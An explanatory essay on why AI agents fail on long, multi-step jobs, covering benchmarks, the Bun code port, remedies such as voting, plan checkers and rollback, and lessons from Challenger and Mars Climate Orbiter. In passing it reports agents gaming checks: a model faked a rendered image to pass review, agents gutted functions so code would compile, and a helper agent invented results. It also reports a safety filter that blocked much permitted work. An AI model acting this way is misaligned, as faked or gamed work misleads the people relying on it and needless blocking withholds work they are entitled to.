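Yuan and colleagues found that in many tasks, agents could usually click, type and write code well enough, but they forgot constraints, overlooked information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. Other failures came from a missing skill. When asked to make a 3D model of a bracket from an engineering drawing, for example, the agents produced plausible shapes with the wrong geometry.

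The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. Yuan and colleagues expect large gains from more monitoring and repair, but this figure doesn't establish that, because an agent can't repair an error it hasn't noticed. A few tasks also included checks for harmful side effects. In one, an agent successfully uploaded a software project but included a secret access key that someone had left in a file.

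### From 32 steps to an open-ended business

The UK AI Security Institute tests agents on a simulated network exercise with 32 steps. It has reported that agents completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts in one evaluation and 6 of 10 in another. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the per-step success rate would be the 32nd root of the completion rate, or about 96.3% and 98.4% respectively. Doubling the completion rate would then require cutting the per-step error rate from about 3.7% to 1.6%.

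These percentages only restate the completion rate, because the steps are neither independent nor equally hard. An agent that always succeeds at 31 steps and succeeds at the remaining one 30% of the time would also complete 30% of its runs. Later steps also depend on what the agent found or did earlier, and an agent that can retry a step may eventually succeed at it despite many errors.

Ten runs is also a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a per-step reliability of 92% to 98.7%. The interval for 6 successes in 10 overlaps substantially with this one, so chance could explain the difference.

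Some jobs have no last step, so they can't be scored by completion rate. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending-machine business, where they ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each of these duties is simple, and the score is the money the agent ends up with. The best models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some, for example by misreading a delivery schedule and then acting as if the goods had arrived. These failures did not clearly coincide with the model's context filling up. The models are old now, but the results show that an average profit can hide occasional severe failures.

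### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 projects from professional freelancers, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan with realistic images of the finished rooms. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The main score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

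The best agent passed 2.5% when the benchmark came out in 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a mid-2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's score predates Claude Fable 5.2, which Hinchcliffe (2026) discusses in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

Larger budgets and a new review process probably contributed to the rise, along with better models. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. The newer ones had $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. They also worked with a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved results but doesn't report by how much.

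Failing a project doesn't necessarily mean that an agent failed to combine its skills. Among the early agents' failures, Scale Labs classed 46% as poor-quality work, such as childlike drawings, which suggests that the agent lacked the skill in the first place. Another 36% were incomplete, and 15% were inconsistent, as when a house changed its design from one view to the next. The last group is the clearest example of parts that may each be acceptable but don't fit together. (A project could fall into more than one group.)

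Agents' success rate on these projects did not fall as human completion time rose, unlike in OSWorld 2.0 and METR's software tasks. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the variety of skills the projects require. A professional can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current agents can't do it. Agents can finish some programming or digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

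The same update shows that letting a model judge whole jobs can be misleading. An automated judge, adjusted to match human reviewers on earlier agents, passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the share that human reviewers passed. To judge a project properly, the judge has to open the files in professional software, which is a difficult job for an agent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only someone who opened the accompanying 3D model would see that the room in the picture didn't exist.

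### Research papers with sound engineering and no finding

An agent can do nearly all the technical work in a job and still produce something worthless. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading conference, in six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

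The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable text, but did none of the research. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

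The agents misjudged what the evidence meant and what to do next. They tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped the ideas when the tests failed, and wrote papers about the negative results. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. One grader pointed out that a few failed attempts to find a useful signal inside a model don't show that there isn't one.

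The agents had more trouble responding to flaws in their papers than detecting them. Each agent could send its paper to a separate reviewer agent that saw only the finished document. The reviewer raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. It never recommended acceptance, though Kirgis and colleagues caution that it may simply reject everything, since it was never given a good paper. The agents responded to its objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. In five other cases, the main agent caught a result that a helper agent had invented or misreported. These agents could therefore repair some errors, but they were much better at correcting a false number than at abandoning a bad plan.

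The graders knew that an agent had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them grade more harshly, although Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers clearly poor. The agents also had to submit something, so they could not report that they had failed to find an answer. Two papers are a very small sample. A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, had similar weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol spent all its money for model use in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining, while the Opus agents left more than half of theirs unspent.

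### Porting Bun

A much larger job went well in May 2026. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, had about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate this code into another language, Rust, in 11 days. The model was an early version of Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude, so his account is not independent. But Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which supports the claim that people already use the new version.

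Unlike the research papers, this job already had a correct answer. The old program defined what the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks could compare them. Bun's developers had written the tests in a third language, so the same tests could run on the Rust version unchanged. When Claude finished the first draft, Sumner writes, "Absolutely none of it worked yet." The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, each with its location, and agents worked through the list. In the first full test run, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23.

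The tests and the compiler therefore exposed most mistakes, so agents could fix them one at a time. In the Markov chain described earlier, this corresponds to a higher recovery rate. It probably mattered more than the accuracy of the first draft, which was unusable.

Working in parallel mainly saved time, since 64 agents running for 11 days can do as much as 700 days of agent work. This was possible because most files could be translated separately. Short tasks also leave less room for an agent's earlier mistakes to mislead it. But running agents in parallel created a new kind of failure. Within minutes of the start, agents in the same folder were hiding or undoing one another's changes, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. Later the tests filled the machine's disk and crashed the machine several times.

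Supervision mattered most where the agents could satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents emptied the functions that had errors. He told the reviewer agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. It would be misleading to call the run autonomous. Sumner spent three hours planning the translation with Claude and tried the process on three files before starting on the other 1,445. He watched the output for most of the 11 days and confirmed that the tests were running before he accepted the new version.

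Every change also went to two reviewer agents, which saw the code but not the reasoning behind it. They caught serious errors that the compiler had not flagged, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Nobody repeated the port without the reviewers, the tests or Sumner, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The post on Bun's website lists 19 known regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one), or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. All have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a check that Rust runs only during development, so the released version skipped it. In another, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests missed all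 19, and reviewers that used the same model as the programmer may have shared its misunderstandings.

The job cost around $165,000 at public prices, according to the post, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The jobs, models and budgets all differed from those behind the rejected papers, so a direct comparison can't show that supervision made the difference. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its use for AI research. However, they had earlier seen a similar agent build and publish a phone app by itself, which also suggests that agents do better when they can check whether the product works.

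### Human help and unfinished business

An agent can finish a job and still need human help along the way. In September 2026, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour research tasks needed human intervention. The figure covers only successes, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail. It also counts rescuing a failing run the same as granting a permission or answering a reasonable question. In the expense-claim task, an agent that asks about a missing receipt is working properly. Intervention rates are therefore most informative when reported with the reason for each intervention.

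Faster work by agents may also do little to increase what an organisation finishes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

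Agent failure could explain some of that gap if much of the extra code is wrong and developers have to reject or rewrite it. But the code may also be good and waiting for someone to review it, or for a manager to decide what to release. Agents may also save their work in smaller pieces, which would raise measured activity without increasing output. A release that nobody downloads may reflect a lack of customers. Totals for activity and releases can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, a company would have to record why each piece of work stopped, counting a rejected change as the agent's failure and an unreviewed one as a delay elsewhere.

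The invoice job could have the same problem. If the agent prepares its payments in ten minutes but the clerk approves payments only on Fridays, a faster agent won't get the supplier paid any sooner. If the clerk sends back half the payments because the prices are wrong, the agent is at fault, even though the company sees the same late payment.

It can be hard to separate delays caused by caution from delays caused by agents' mistakes. Sumner accepted the Rust version of Bun into the main code on 14 May, but Willison noted that the latest official release on 19 July was still the Zig version from 12 May. By early July, Bun's developers had put the new code through 11 rounds of security review and fixed the 19 regressions. Some of that time went to ordinary caution about a large change, and some to repairing the agents' mistakes.

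## Tests of splitting, checking, voting and recovery

Experiments that add one remedy at a time to the same model can measure how much each contributes, which Sumner's port of Bun could not. The largest gains so far come from settings where a program can check whether a step is correct.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. A model that writes out the whole solution can usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, and fails beyond that.

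In Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, each call to the model covers a single move. The input contains the rules, the previous move, the position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't move it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and the harness passes both to the next call. No call includes the earlier history, so there is no long record of mistakes to cause self-conditioning.

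The harness then takes a vote on each move. It collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers match, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image in which the wrong one wins. The first contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that all s moves are right is therefore

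[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand, using a single answer per move would leave practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of completion to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

The approximate cost of the whole task is

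c × s × k / [v(2p − 1)],

where c is the cost of one answer and v is the share of answers that the harness accepts as valid. If it accepts every answer, a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle requires the following:

| Error rate per answer | Lead needed | Average answers per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

A cheap model can therefore be the better choice even if it makes more mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. They calculated that the more expensive reasoning models would have raised the total cost even if they never made a mistake, because the task would still take a million calls.

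Voting is affordable here only because each call covers so few moves. At a 1% error rate per move, asking for 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost, and asking for 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000. Long answers almost never match exactly, so the harness would have to collect a huge number of them before any answer got ahead.

The harness also discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. These long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

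MAKER made every move correctly, though one move needed 18 votes. In published examples of the wrong answers, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk. If only 40% of the answers for a move are right and the wrong ones all match, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it only 2% of the time. One such move would probably have ruined the run, and requiring a larger lead would have made that more likely.

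Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared errors beforehand by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. But at an error rate near one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors. If one error in ten recurred, a test of that size would find no overlap about a third of the time.

### Why the puzzle is unusually easy to split

Every input contained a working strategy, so the model didn't have to plan. All the moves were the same kind of task, so a sample of them gave a good estimate of the error rate. A short list described the position exactly, leaving out nothing the next call needed. The harness could count votes by checking whether two answers were identical. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether a model can carry out a very long plan.

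The invoice job has few of these features. Extracting a total from a scan has one right answer, so voting is possible. Deciding whether to dispute a delivery charge may have several defensible answers, and two good letters to the supplier will use different words. The job also has no complete description of its current state. If the harness gives each call only the facts that call seems to need and omits the contract amendment, every voter will lack it.

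In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model split the problems itself. Some agents divided a multiplication into two simpler problems and a way to combine the results, while others voted on the divisions and the solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six digits. This means a person doesn't need to write the plan, but multiplication still has exact rules and one correct answer.

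### Voters that make the same mistake

Engineers tested the value of independent copies long before language models. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, but in 1,255 cases at least two failed together, far more often than independence would predict. In two cases, eight failed at once. The students had worked separately, so copying couldn't explain the overlap. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

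Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions have four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

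Suppose two models read the same 1,000 invoices, each gets 100 totals wrong, and the harness sends every disagreement to a clerk. Suppose also that when both models get an invoice wrong, they give the same wrong total 60% of the time.

| | Errors independent | Half of each model's errors on the same invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Same wrong total, so no alarm | 6 | 30 |
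| Disagreements sent to the clerk | 184 | 120 |

The pair with shared errors lets through five times as many wrong totals but raises fewer alarms. A company that chose the pair that interrupts the clerk less often would therefore choose the worse one.

A second model helps most with errors that vary from run to run, such as swapping two digits. It helps little when the instructions are ambiguous, the scan cuts off a line, or it is given only the first model's summary. In these cases, as with the outdated price list, a separate source such as the purchase order can help more than another model.

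Voters can also become less independent if they argue before voting. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes MAKER as an example of the cross-checking its theory supports. But its basic theory doesn't cover debates between agents, because an agent's messages can be persuasive and confident but wrong.

### Checking a plan against explicit rules

A program that contains the rules of a task can check a plan without relying on agreement between models. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests such a checker on plans for a simulated household robot. The language model writes a list of actions, such as walking to the fridge, opening it and grasping a potato. The harness has a graph of the rooms and objects, and rules for what each of nine actions requires and changes. Before the robot moves, the harness steps through the plan on the graph to find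 rule violations.

The program repairs some violations itself when the fix is obvious. For example, it inserts an instruction to walk to the potato if the robot is too far away to grasp it, or to open the fridge if the potato is shut inside. It returns other problems to the model with a description of what went wrong, up to five times.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues tested feedback and automatic repair separately and together on 100 tasks, which needed about 12 actions on average. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

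| Check | Success | Model calls per task | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 1.0 | 13.3 s |
| Feedback to the model | 76.4% | 2.7 | 24.6 s |
| Repair by the program | 76.2% | 1.0 | 13.5 s |
| Both | 91.8% | 1.5 | 15.5 s |

The program's repairs helped as much as repeated feedback, with fewer than half the calls. For the even smaller Qwen3-4B, the repairs helped more than feedback, with success rates of 67.7% and 55.4% respectively. A weak model may therefore be unable to use an accurate description of its own mistake.

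The checker also helped newer models. On 100 instructions that each combined several household tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 38.6% to 99.4%, with almost no increase in planning time. Models this strong presumably know that a fridge has to be open before food can be taken out, so their low scores without the checker suggest that they left out actions the simulator requires.

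The scores are so high partly because the checker and the simulator apply the same kind of symbolic rules. A more detailed simulator gave the same outcome on all 100 single tasks, but the experiment didn't test whether a real arm could reach the potato or hold on to it. The checker also compares the plan with the goal that the system extracted from the instruction, so it can pass a plan that fetches the wrong object. In the test with several tasks per instruction, 21 of the 38 remaining failures came from errors in identifying the objects, before planning began.

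Someone also has to write the rules, and rules alone aren't enough. A planner that used only the difference between the present and desired graphs completed 60.2% of the instructions that contained several tasks. It failed whenever a task needed an appliance, because the graph didn't show, for example, that washing a plate meant running the dishwasher. The language model supplied that knowledge.

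### Reviewing an answer without new evidence

A model can also review its own work, which costs one more call and needs no rules. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The review changes accuracy by

(1 − a)f − ah.

If a model is 90% accurate, a review that corrects 30% of its wrong answers and makes 4% of its right answers wrong lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The same 4% error rate does more harm when the model starts out more accurate, because it applies to more right answers.

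In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of reviewing its own answers and to 89% after a second. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones that check their work while they reason may do better. In their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues still conclude from earlier studies that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence.

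The GAVEL results are compatible with this. Qwen3-8B corrected many of its plans after receiving feedback from the harness on which action would fail and why. A failing software test or a bank's rejection can serve the same purpose. But this evidence may have no effect if the harness only adds it to the record. Agents ignored contradictory evidence in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, so a check is safer if it can stop the next action.

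### Going back to an earlier state

Finding an error doesn't undo its effects. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that saves the agent's record and working folder before every model call. An agent that gets stuck can list the saved points, choose one and write itself a note about what went wrong. The harness then restores the record and folder to that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

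They tested it on 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 hidden requirements each. After each submission, a program told the agent which requirement it had failed first. A run ended in failure if five submissions in a row failed at the same requirement. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Response to a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
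| Continue, with a safety model reviewing every action | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| Return to a chosen point | 87.8 | 51.2 |

In one task, the agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then list a set of files, leaving six deliberately damaged ones unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but ran the listing program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files. When it tried to continue, it made new damaged files that didn't match the originals. Starting again restored the originals but discarded the repair, and 26 new attempts all failed. With AgentRewind, it returned to the point just before the listing, kept the repaired library and completed the task.

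Partly returning an agent to an earlier state can be worse than letting it continue. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's record but not the files, GPT-5.4's success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when it simply continued. The restored record described files that had since changed. Restoring both without the note gave 51.2%, possibly because the agent repeated its mistake. Restoring the files but leaving the discarded work in the record gave 65.9%.

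Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and started two new attempts from each. Agents that could only continue rescued 8% of the runs, and agents that could go back rescued 30%. Both attempts had the same starting point, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap.

The results with the safety model show the risk of making checks too strict. The harness blocked any action that this small model, with about 4 billion parameters, classified as unsafe or for which its output was unreadable. GPT-5.4's success rate fell by almost half. Some of the blocks may have been sensible, since one stopped an agent from rewriting a file that it had been instructed to treat as evidence. Completion rates don't measure how much damage the other blocks prevented.

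The benchmark may favour going back, because Zhuang and colleagues built it around ordinary operations that are hard to undo, such as overwriting a source file. However, every task could also be solved without going back. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, AgentRewind succeeded on 83.1%, against 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting again. AgentRewind's lead over continuing amounts to about four tasks. The researchers set no limits on time or tokens, so the strategies may have used different amounts of each.

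AgentRewind also depended on a program that reported unmet requirements. An invoice agent could return to the contract search and choose a newer price only if something first flagged €3.70 as wrong.

### Actions that a harness can't take back

AgentRewind restores only the files in the working folder. It recovers the earlier part of a run from its log without repeating the actions, which prevents one kind of duplicate action. But an agent that returns to a point before a payment may still pay again, unless its note mentions the first payment.

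The agent also may not know whether an action took effect. If the connection drops after it sends a payment but before the bank replies, sending it again could pay the supplier twice, and moving on could leave the supplier unpaid. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery from this kind of uncertainty. It has 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, messaging and databases, and measures recovery separately from skill at the task. Its experiments use two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

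One recovery method in *UndoBench*, EvoUndo-RB1, keeps a log of the changes it has requested. Under the benchmark's rules, it couldn't check with the remote system whether a change had gone through, and it had no list of actions that would reverse one. Without this information, which a better model would also have lacked, it resorted to a limited number of retries in the nine test workflows where a later action could have made up for a mistake.

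A payment harness can choose a payment reference before the first attempt, store it where a return to an earlier state won't erase it, and check that reference with the bank before sending anything again. If the model handled this instead, it might change the reference on the second attempt.

### Adding more agents

Several agents can divide a job or check one another, but they also have to exchange information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the harness joined the agents' separate outputs. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent assigned and reviewed the work. In decentralised teams, the agents discussed the work with one another, and hybrid teams combined discussion with a coordinator. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier,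 and gave teams and single agents the same tools and similar computing budgets.

| Work | Success of one agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

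The average over all benchmarks and teams was a loss of 0.3%. Financial analysis gained because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied the firm's operations. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. The team assigned one agent to look up a recipe, which takes a moment, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The agents' messages used up part of a fixed budget without saving any work.

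Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time, and a high starting score leaves less room for gains anyway. The study's full statistical model, which included measures of coordination, explained about 37% of the variation in held-out results. A version with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%.

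The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures use the tokens in the agents' records to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often teams fail. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, with average success rates of 37.0% and 46.6% respectively. The amplification measure also didn't help predict success once the model included the other measures. The poor results of independent teams aren't evidence against voting, because the harness never compared the agents' answers.

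Larger teams also use more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built web applications together. Total token use kept increasing with team size, while use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. These figures don't measure errors, so a team of about eight may not make the fewest mistakes.

### Checks for the invoice job

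Most steps of the invoice job need the result of an earlier one, so a team of agents would probably add more messages than useful work. Separate agents might help at the start of a busy month, when there are many invoices to read. The other remedies can protect particular steps:

| Step | Check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the emails | A program lists the supplier's messages and confirms that the agent opened each one | The supplier wrote from an unfamiliar address |
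| Extract the figures | Two models read the invoice separately, and a program adds up the lines | Both misread the same unclear scan |
| Check the contract | A second search looks only for amendments, and a program compares the price with the purchase order | Nobody filed the amendment or updated the order |
| Correct the spreadsheet | The harness saves a copy and confirms that only the intended cells changed | The agent entered a wrong price in the right cell |
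| Decide on disputes | A clerk reviews large or unusual items | The clerk approves them out of habit |
| Pay the rest | The harness compares the payment with the approved total and the stored account, and fixes its reference in advance | The approved total is wrong |
| Notify the supplier | A program compares the letter with the list of disputed items | The list is wrong |

Suppose the agent does each step correctly 95% of the time and each check catches nine errors in ten. If errors are independent, the whole job succeeds 97% of the time, compared with 70% without the checks. But if an amendment is missing from the company's files in a further 2% of jobs, the success rate falls to about 95%. Better checks on the later steps can't prevent those failures, because they all compare the payment with the same outdated price.

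False alarms add up as well. If each of the seven checks wrongly stops 3% of correct jobs, a clerk has to review 19% of all correct jobs. The company could make the checks on the spreadsheet and the letter less sensitive, since both are easy to correct later. It has more reason to accept false alarms before a payment.

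## Comparisons with engineering and production: where they hold and fail

Engineers have long used checks, backups and votes in rockets, chemical plants and production lines. The case for these methods comes from that experience and depends on how the parts of those systems behave. Agents resemble those systems only in some respects, so a lesson from rockets may apply to the payment in the invoice job but be wrong for the steps before it.

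### One joint and its backup

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to one joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint, then weakened or burned through the external fuel tank. The Commission concluded that the main engines, the orbiter, the payload and the tank itself had not contributed to the leak.

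The accident is a clear example of a series system failing. The shuttle needed every joint to hold, and nothing later in the flight could make up for a leak. Only an agent's irreversible steps, such as the payment, are like this. The comparison therefore supports guarding the payment, but it gives little reason to expect that every mistake will ruin the job.

The joint also had a second O-ring, which was supposed to seal it if the first didn't. But cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape. A compressed O-ring recovers five times as fast at 75 °F (24 °C) as at 30 °F (−1 °C), and the joint was at about 28 °F. When the pressure of ignition opened a gap in the joint, the rings probably didn't spring back fast enough to fill it. Rainwater may also have frozen in the joint and pushed the second ring out of place. One cold night could therefore disable both rings, which makes this a possible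 common-cause failure.

The Commission found other weaknesses in the backup when it reviewed the history of the design. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, first proposed two different types of seal, partly because they depended on different manufacturing tolerances. It then switched to two seals of the same type, which made the rocket easier to assemble. To make room for two rings, Thiokol also made part of the joint longer than in the older Titan rocket, which had one ring. The longer part bent more under pressure, which helped widen the gap that the backup had to seal.

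In 1980 NASA classed the joint as having a backup, although the document that did so warned that nobody could verify that the second ring would work once pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. In December 1982 NASA changed the classification to "Criticality 1", which the Commission explains as a failure point without a backup. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases. At the time, engineers judged the backup by the geometry of the joint and did not consider how temperature affected the rubber.

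A harness in which a second model checks the first can likewise have a backup that doesn't work in practice. To find out whether it works, a company would have to test it under conditions that make the first model fail, such as a blurred scan or a missing contract amendment. Average results can hide failures under those conditions. The O-rings showed heat damage or leaks in only four of the 21 shuttle launches at 61 °F (16 °C) or above, but in every colder launch. Challenger's last launch was at 36 °F, 15 degrees colder than any before it. The earlier launches, which were mostly warm, were a poor guide to that one, for the same reason that practice on isolated operations can be a poor guide to a composed task.

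A check can also damage what it tests. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to look for leaks. They later raised the test pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch so that the putty in the joint couldn't hide a leaking ring. The higher pressure probably blew holes in the putty, which then let hot gas reach the ring. O-ring problems occurred in these joints on 14% of the flights tested at the lower pressure and 56% at the higher one. Checks on agents can also have side effects. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, the safety model almost halved GPT-5.4's success rate.

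### A mismatch of units

Mars Climate Orbiter is the usual example of a system whose parts worked individually but were connected incorrectly. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), ground software gave the effect of the spacecraft's thruster firings in pound-seconds, but the navigation software read these values as newton-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45.

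Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The spacecraft had a solar panel on only one side, so sunlight kept building up a turning force that the thrusters had to counter. A daily half-turn would have cancelled this effect, but engineers had removed it from the plan, and the navigators never heard about this. Over nine months, the spacecraft drifted about 170 km from its intended path.

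| Estimate of the closest approach to Mars | Altitude |
|---|---|
| Planned at the last course correction | 226 km |
| During the following week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Recalculated after the loss | 57 km |
| Lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive | 80 km |

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter was partly due to a faulty component, not just a bad connection between components. The ground program violated a written specification that required metric units, and testing that program alone against its specification would have exposed the mistake. *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), an early press release from JPL, which managed the mission, described the cause as two teams using different units. That description makes the fault sound more evenly shared than it was.

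The navigators had several chances to find the error. Within about a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, they could see that something was wrong with the numbers, but they relied on email instead of filing a formal problem report. The spacecraft also did the same calculation on board, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn of them until long after launch. After the loss, they discussed the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers on 27 September, and the cause was known two days later. SpaceRef's copy of the press release, *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, includes the remark that the problem "was not the error" but the failure to detect it.

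The comparison holds for agents wherever one step has to accept a value from another without checking it. The €3.70 in the spreadsheet has no date attached, so the payment step has no way to detect that the price expired on 1 July. A harness could require every price to include its currency, unit, source and period of validity, and a program could reject any price that lacks one of them. An agent could still write the wrong date, but a later check would have something to compare. The Orbiter also shows that a second source is useful only if someone looks at it.

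### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) gives cleaner examples. In one, a computer at an English chemical plant controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of water into its cooling system. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong. The computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water at a low flow, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

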